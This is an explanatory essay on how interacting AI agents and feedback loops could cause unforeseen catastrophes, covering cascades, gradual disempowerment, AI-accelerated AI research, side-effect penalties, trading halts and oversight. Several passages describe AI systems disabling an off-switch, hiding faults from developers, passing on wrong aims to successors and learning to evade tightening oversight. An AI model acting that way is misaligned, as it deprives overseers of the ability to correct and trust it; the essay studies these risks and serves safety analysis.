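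Research on high-reliability organisations offers the main reply. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Staff look for small signs of trouble, report their own mistakes and rehearse emergencies. In a crisis, the person with the best information decides, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier. These practices can prevent many accidents that nobody predicted.

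The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls behind a safety record that looked excellent. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland near the radar base it was assigned to monitor. If it had hit the base, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

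The research on reliable organisations supports the idea that one careful company can run AI agents safely, but it is weaker evidence that a whole market of agents would be safe. An aircraft carrier's crew share a goal and know their equipment well, whereas agents in a market belong to rival firms that have reasons to hide their mistakes, and developers replace the underlying models every few months.

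### How large can a cascade become?

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. A software fault had disabled the control room's alarms, so the operators didn't realise what was happening. The power shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost electricity. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

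Such cascades are hard to see coming because a few extra connections between firms can multiply the damage from the next fault, although nothing looks different until that fault occurs. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, and extra connections raise R. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting itself. That is 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until there is little left to fail.

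In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines a cascade across sectors in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Faulty AI systems then disrupt hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario shows how the sectors could be linked, but as a thought experiment it can't show how strong the links are. The outcome depends on their strength, just as it depends on R in the simpler example.

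Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic also supports the objection, because most economies were growing again within a year or two. A cascade would do permanent damage only if it also destroyed people's ability to repair it.

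### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could weaken institutions until a moderate shock makes them collapse. Most writing about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, instead describes a single decisive event.

She names several reinforcing loops that could lead to a catastrophe. In one, governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. In another, people who can afford to adapt to AI gain the most from it, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. In a third, people who have been manipulated by an AI system once may be easier to manipulate again.

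In the fishery, slow damage can combine with a sudden shock to cause a collapse. Raising the yearly catch from 120 to 124.8 tonnes lowers the stock only from 600 tonnes to 520, so the fish would seem to be doing nearly as well. But the sudden loss needed to start a collapse falls by four-fifths, from 200 tonnes to 40.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow route to catastrophe that needs no shock. People influence governments by voting and companies by choosing what to buy, but both also serve people because they need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. The need for human work creates a balancing loop, because a government that mistreats its people risks losing taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

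The feedback loop between a state and its citizens weakens if AI does the work. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue. If wage taxes provide only 10% of its revenue, the same strike reduces it by 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to ones that live on oil income, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

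Feedback loops can also reinforce themselves. If firms expect AI to take over a job, they train fewer people for it, and the shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion in ways that bring more profit. Culture can also be part of a loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic personality called Sydney. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and even some models from other companies now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

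Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, for example, they become dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. This could harm them even if every AI system follows its instructions correctly. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

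The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all roles. If human work remains essential in even a few areas, strikes and resignations there could still have a large effect.

### Would people resist in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and for including only feedback loops that make the danger worse. But people act on what they expect to happen. They form movements, demand laws and refuse to use products, so a forecast of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

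This criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss balancing loops at length and argue that AI will weaken them. They also argue that if people noticed the problem and tried to coordinate, companies would use their growing power against those efforts. But neither they nor Kasirzadeh estimate how strong the opposition would be, so they can't show whether it would succeed. Kasirzadeh recommends system dynamics simulations as a next step.

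Resistance could also be disruptive. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden upheaval before the technology arrives. A balancing loop that acts late and then too strongly can cause swings, as it did in the tank.

The two routes leave different amounts of time for correction. In a fast cascade, people may have only seconds. Automatic safeguards can still work, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash, but only if they are already in place. Gradual disempowerment would leave years, which strengthens the objection that voters and governments would notice. However, the obvious warning signs could be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so people might see no reason to act while they still had the most power to do so.

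### AI that speeds up AI research

Correction also becomes harder if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The extreme form of this reinforcing loop is *recursive self-improvement*, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

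The loop already operates in a weaker form. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published an account in September of how it uses AI to speed up its research.

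Anthropic's figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

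The estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began to develop models trained to reason at length.

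Several balancing loops could slow AI development. In one, as AI takes over the easy research tasks, the tasks it still does badly limit the pace. People are still better at choosing which research problems matter and at recognising dead ends. According to Globaia's summary of the METR assessment, AI mostly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

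Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an author at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast. Suppose, for example, that experiments take up three-eighths of a project's time. Doing everything else five times as fast would halve the total time. Even if everything else took no time, progress would be only 2.7 times as fast, unless the company got more computers or needed fewer experiments.

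Research may also get harder as the easiest improvements run out. Suppose each step of progress makes research 25% faster, and the first step takes 12 months. If each step is 10% harder than the one before, the second takes 10.6 months and the third 9.3, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some other limit. If each step is instead 30% harder, the second takes 12.5 months and progress slows down, even though AI is speeding up research just as much. We can't tell which case we are in by measuring today's speedup.

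METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. But as Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and would probably end very badly, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could choose to stop.

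Alarm about the speed of AI progress could itself become a balancing loop. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, but such calls won't slow anything until companies or governments act on them. Meanwhile, if AI improves twice as fast, a safety review that takes a year will be twice as out of date when it is published.

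### Misuse and AI with its own aims

Unforeseen feedback could lead to a catastrophe even if nobody used AI to do harm and every AI system was obedient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and the work of many agents. This danger gets less attention than misuse or AI systems that resist control and pursue aims their developers never intended.

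The dangers can combine. Kasirzadeh's cascade starts with a deliberate attack, and the attack does so much damage because the grids, markets and hospitals depend on each other. An AI system that sought power would gain it more easily if governments and companies had already stopped making their own decisions.

The research loop could also magnify small faults in AI systems. If an AI system with slightly wrong aims helps build its successor, it may pass those aims on or make them worse. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." A developer would have to find such a fault early, because later versions might be better at hiding it.

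### How likely is it?

Sceptics can point out that societies have many balancing loops. When something becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. Insurers charge more for dangerous practices, courts award damages, and voters remove governments. These loops helped to contain past failures of automation. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades after the flash crash, and engineers restored power after the 2003 blackout.

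This record is reassuring about ordinary failures, but it is weak evidence about very rare ones. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from automation has been constant for 40 years. Forty years without one rules out, by the usual 95% standard, only a yearly chance above about 7%. A yearly chance of 1% would fit the record, yet it would mean a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over the next 40 years. AI agents that act by themselves have been in wide use for only a few years, so their record is even less informative.

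No one has a validated estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh notes that numerical estimates of existential risk from AI rely on scarce or unreliable data. Breaking the argument into its four premises doesn't solve this, because the total depends heavily on the probability assigned to each. If the premises are treated as independent, giving each a 50% chance yields a total of 6%, while giving each 80% yields 41%. But they aren't independent, because tightly connected systems also tend to be the hardest to predict and to correct in time.

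## What can be done about effects that cannot be foreseen?

People who manage rivers, fisheries and markets have long had to act on models they know are wrong. Their methods usually give up some performance under expected conditions to limit the damage if something unexpected happens. AI researchers have tried to build similar caution into agents, and regulators and companies set limits that apply regardless of what an agent's model predicts.

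### Choosing an action that holds up in most models

Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which starts from a proposed action instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the action in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most of them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that relying on predictions when dealing with problems like climate change can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

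Suppose the manager of the fishery knows only that the growth rate is 0.50, 0.47 or 0.44. Starting from 500 tonnes of fish, the total catch over 100 years would be:

| Yearly catch | Growth rate 0.50 | Growth rate 0.47 | Growth rate 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes | 12,000 | 5,200 (fish gone in year 44) | 2,500 (fish gone in year 21) |
| 100 tonnes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A manager whose best estimate of the growth rate is 0.50 would choose a catch of 120. Choosing 100 gives up a sixth of the catch if that estimate is right, but saves the fish if it is wrong. The manager can work out what would justify the riskier choice without assigning a probability to each growth rate. If the two lower rates are equally likely, a catch of 120 is better on average only when the manager is at least 75% sure that the rate is 0.50. People who disagree about the growth rate may still agree that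 nobody is that sure.

An adaptive rule does better still. If the manager starts at 120 and switches permanently to 100 once the stock falls below 450 tonnes, the totals are 12,000, 10,360 and 10,100. These figures assume exact fish counts. A false alarm would reduce the catch by 20 tonnes a year, much less than losing the fish would.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, has used this approach since a 2012 study with RAND. For its draft plan, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the bureau tested several ways of running the river's two main reservoirs in 1,200 possible futures. For each option, it looked for the average river flow at which Lake Powell would be likely to drop, at least once in 20 years, to a warning level just above the point where its dam can't generate power. Under an option called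 Basic Coordination, this was likely at 13.1 million acre-feet a year or less, a threshold above the river's latest 20-year average of 12.7 million. Under Enhanced Coordination, the threshold was 9.7 million, but that option protects the reservoirs by cutting water deliveries much more in dry years. With flows below 10 million acre-feet, even the two most protective options left Lake Mead below its own warning level more than half the time.

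The analysis didn't settle who should take the cuts. The government finished its plan in August without an agreement among the seven states that share the river, as Winslow (2026) reports in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes a ten-year framework with detailed rules for the first two years. Officials can then adjust the rules every two years and can cut deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada by up to 40%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes final review on Lake Powell, Lake Mead reservoirs* (2026). Lake Powell and Lake Mead had both reached record lows by the time the plan was final.

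Some experts quoted in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* objected that the draft's flow estimates don't account for future scarcity caused by climate change. If they are right, the stress test was too mild, and some actions may look robust only because nobody simulated the conditions in which they would fail.

### Treating actions as experiments

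In adaptive management, an approach from the 1970s, managers choose actions partly to learn from them, then monitor the results, update their models and choose again. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting limits this way since 1995. After each round of monitoring, the Service changes how much weight it gives to competing models of the duck population. But none of those models includes climate change, which is making them less useful. On the Tallapoosa River, managers spent nearly a decade monitoring the effects of a dam. Their formal model reduced the river to three states and four possible flow rules, and people still disagree about which flows are best.

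An experiment should be reversible, but the effects of a reversible experiment may be too small to detect. Suppose the fishery's manager raises the yearly catch from 120 to 130 tonnes, starting with a stock of 500 tonnes. After five years the stock is down to 475, and it would recover if the catch returned to 120. But fish counts are off by 30 tonnes, so the manager can't detect a drop of 25. By year 15 the drop is 90 tonnes and fairly clear, but two years later the stock will fall below 400, and returning to a catch of 120 will be too late. With 16 similar lakes, the manager could average the counts and detect the decline within five years. Few managers have that many similar systems, and those who manage an economy have no second one to test on.

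Institutional problems are often a bigger obstacle to experimenting than statistical ones. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which never got as far as an experiment. He blames too little money for monitoring, decision makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to lead the work. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, a scientist estimates that perhaps 10 of 50 attempts changed policy. In the few cases where managers took the results seriously, fishermen or other affected people had helped to choose and evaluate the policies. An AI agent could run experiments more cheaply than a fisheries agency, but the people affected would still have to accept them.

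### When is a richer model worth the trouble?

A manager who can't experiment on a lake can use a simulation instead. The traditional method is to simplify the simulation until it is simple enough to solve exactly. For a fishery with one species, the solution is usually to leave a fixed stock in the water each year and catch everything above it. A model with several species is too complex to solve exactly, but an agent can learn a good approximate solution by trial and error.

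*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023), from Carl Boettiger's group at Berkeley, tested which is better. The group trained a small neural network for an hour or less on each of four simulated fisheries. They compared it with the fixed-stock rule and a rule that catches a constant fraction of the fish, after tuning both rules on the same simulations. Each run lasted up to 200 simulated years, but ended early with a penalty if any species nearly died out.

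With one species, the network rediscovered the fixed-stock rule. With three species, all the methods did about equally well when boats caught only one of them. The network did better than the other methods when boats caught two, and it still did better when the growth rate of one species gradually halved. Most early collapses involved the third species, a predator that nobody fished. The simple rules did not account for the predator, while the network reduced the catch of its prey when the predator became scarce.

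These results show the value of a rich model when it is correct. The researchers varied the simulation's parameters at random but retrained the network each time, so it never had to manage a lake that differed from its simulation. It also knew the exact size of every stock. The researchers suggest training one network on many different models, which would resemble robust decision making, but leave this for later work.

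In a more realistic test, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated walleye in Canadian lakes, with measurement errors of about 10% and occasional years when huge numbers of young fish survive. Well-tuned simple rules matched the networks when the goal was the largest total catch or the steadiest catch. But when only large trophy fish counted, a network that also received the average weight of the fish did about 30% better than the best alternative. After a year with many young fish, it delayed heavy fishing until they had grown.

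A rich model is worth having when the goal or the danger depends on something the simple rule doesn't measure, such as the predator or the size of the fish. Otherwise, a simple rule can work as well and is easier to check.

### Penalties on side effects

AI researchers have tried to make agents cautious about effects that nobody listed in advance. (The path-specific objectives described earlier protect only parts of the world that a designer has named.) *Relative reachability* penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of state y from state x as

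R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all the agent's possible policies, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. The agent loses β·d from its reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty and

d = (1/|S|)·Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum covers all |S| states s, x is the current state, and b is a baseline state. Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with a vase, which makes 20 states with the vase whole or broken. With γ = 1, there is no penalty for moving around. The penalty for breaking the vase is β/2, because the robot can never again reach the ten of the 20 states in which the vase is whole.

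*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has several extra reward functions, and estimates the most it could still earn from each one after taking action a in state s. If Qᵢ(s, a) is this estimate for function i, the agent maximises

r(s, a) − λ·Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

where r is its ordinary reward, λ is the strength of the penalty and a₀ is a default action such as doing nothing. If doing nothing would let the agent earn 10 from each of two functions, an action that changes these amounts to 4 and 13 costs λ × 9/20. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gaining power it doesn't need.

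Researchers compared the methods in grid-worlds, simple simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has to get past a box without pushing it into a corner where it would be stuck for good. The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in these experiments, agents using attainable utility preservation were cautious but still did their tasks, even when the extra reward functions were random. These agents also did better than agents using a reachability method, which didn't stop an agent from disabling its off-switch.

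Choosing a baseline is hard because the world also changes without the agent. If a shop's agent compares the present with the day it started, every umbrella a customer buys counts as a side effect, so the agent has a reason to stop people from buying them. If it instead compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, and is penalized for all changes, it could repair a leaking roof and then reduce the penalty by letting the rain back in. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, but doing nothing can also cause harm. In the flash crash, programs that stopped trading left some shares without buyers.

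A step-by-step comparison can also miss slow damage. With γ = 1, a catch of 130 tonnes a year incurs no reachability penalty until the fish are gone, because until then the stock would recover if the agent stopped fishing. The penalty doesn't account for the fact that the agent won't stop. A lower γ would help, since a smaller stock takes longer to recover.

The penalties are weakest against effects that nobody foresaw, because the agent calculates them from its own estimates of what it could still do. If its model leaves out a feedback loop, the penalties don't count harm caused through that loop. They can also miss harm that many agents cause together. If 100 boats each catch an extra 0.1 tonnes, no single boat changes the lake much, but together they remove an extra 10 tonnes.

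Designers must also choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent runs, in a way that guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. A limit on frequency suits small, repeated harms but offers little protection against a disaster that can happen only once.

### Halts, caps and staged release

Limits outside the agent don't depend on its model of the system. The spending caps in the beer game, for example, reduced costs without changing how the agents made decisions. Trading halts work similarly. An exchange pauses trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to check what is happening and buyers time to return. The five-second pause during the flash crash is the best-known success.

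A halt can also make traders rush to sell before it starts. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model how this could happen. Someone who must sell today and sees the market approaching the limit has a reason to sell immediately. The sale pushes the market closer to the limit and gives others the same reason to sell, so a halt meant to calm the market adds a reinforcing loop to it.

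This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening. After the pause, its loss reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the rule may not have caused the whole rush.

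In March 2020, US exchanges halted all share trading on four days after falls of 7%, and a later review by exchanges and trading firms found no clear sign of a rush to sell. One possible reason is that the next US limit was at 13%, so traders had little need to hurry when the market reopened. In China, the next limit was only two percentage points beyond the first.

Halts can also interfere with one another. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold a basket of shares, and pauses in some of the shares they held made the funds harder to price.

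Staged release limits damage by giving a new system to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty 2024 update to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of millions, and the company could have stopped the release then. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

This works for faults that show up quickly on a single machine, but some effects appear only at full scale. Waymo's confirmation procedure, for example, had worked when the company had fewer cars. Some pricing algorithms raise profit margins only when all the local competitors use them, so a trial in one shop would miss the effect.

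### Testing and watching the whole system

Developers can look for unexpected effects before release by simulating many agents together. They can mix copies of the new agent with older versions, rivals' agents and simulated people, then change the proportions and add shocks such as a power cut. They should measure results for the whole system, such as average prices or how much orders vary, and repeat each test because results can differ widely between runs.

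The number of possible mixtures of agents grows quickly. If five sellers can each use any of ten agents, there are 2,002 possible mixtures, and running each one 30 times would take 60,060 simulations. A developer also can't test rivals' agents that are secret or don't exist yet. Such tests are therefore better at finding serious weaknesses than at showing that a system is safe.

Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to test their algorithms before using them, check that their systems can handle twice the recent peak volume, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must provide environments for this testing. But each firm tests mainly its own programs, and the 2010 flash crash showed that programs can contribute to a crash without behaving unusually.

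Rules for AI developers also deal mostly with one company's system at a time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it provides for monitoring after release, which must cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant." Each provider would still monitor its own product and might not have access to competitors' data.

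Someone who sees the whole system can notice things that no participant can. During the flash crash, each high-frequency trading firm could see its own trades, but only someone with everyone's records could see that the firms were mostly passing contracts back and forth.

US regulators took almost five months to explain the flash crash of May 2010. In 2012 they ordered the industry to build a single record of share and option trades, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. Firms generally report by the next morning, so the record can help regulators investigate a crash but not stop it. Monitoring is a balancing loop with a delay, so a fast system also needs automatic limits.

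### Can anyone control a system that adapts?

Some AI researchers doubt that ordinary engineering can control complex adaptive systems, whose parts respond to each other and to whoever tries to control them. For example, when a city builds a new road to relieve congestion, the road can attract enough new drivers to fill it. Adding backup parts or dividing the system into separate modules doesn't solve this problem, because both methods rely on the rest of the system staying the same.

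Any control that people can observe becomes part of the system they respond to, which is a reason to doubt every method above. Traders learn what triggers trading halts, and a limit on each boat's catch may lead people to buy more boats. Developers who know how a regulator will simulate their agents can train the agents to pass.

But one failed attempt doesn't show that a system is uncontrollable. Regulators can see how people respond to a rule and change it, as China's did within four days. They can learn this way only if the failure is survivable and happens soon enough for them to trace its cause. Doubts about control are therefore most serious when the harm is slow or irreversible.

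The same researchers suggest making sure from the start that an AI model clearly gains nothing from bad behaviour. If oversight begins weak and tightens gradually, the model may learn to evade each new version, much as low doses of antibiotics let resistant bacteria survive. But a sudden limit is also risky, as the rush to sell in China suggests.

They also recommend using many different AI systems, so that one fault doesn't affect them all. This would have helped with the stalled taxis. Simulated sellers were also less likely to keep prices high when they used different learning methods or had different goals. But developers then have more combinations of systems to test.

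Another suggestion is to build large systems only by extending small ones that have proved safe, and not to build some systems at all. Not building a system is the only precaution here that doesn't depend on someone detecting a problem in time. But it gives up the system's benefits, and it prevents the harm only if competitors don't build it either.
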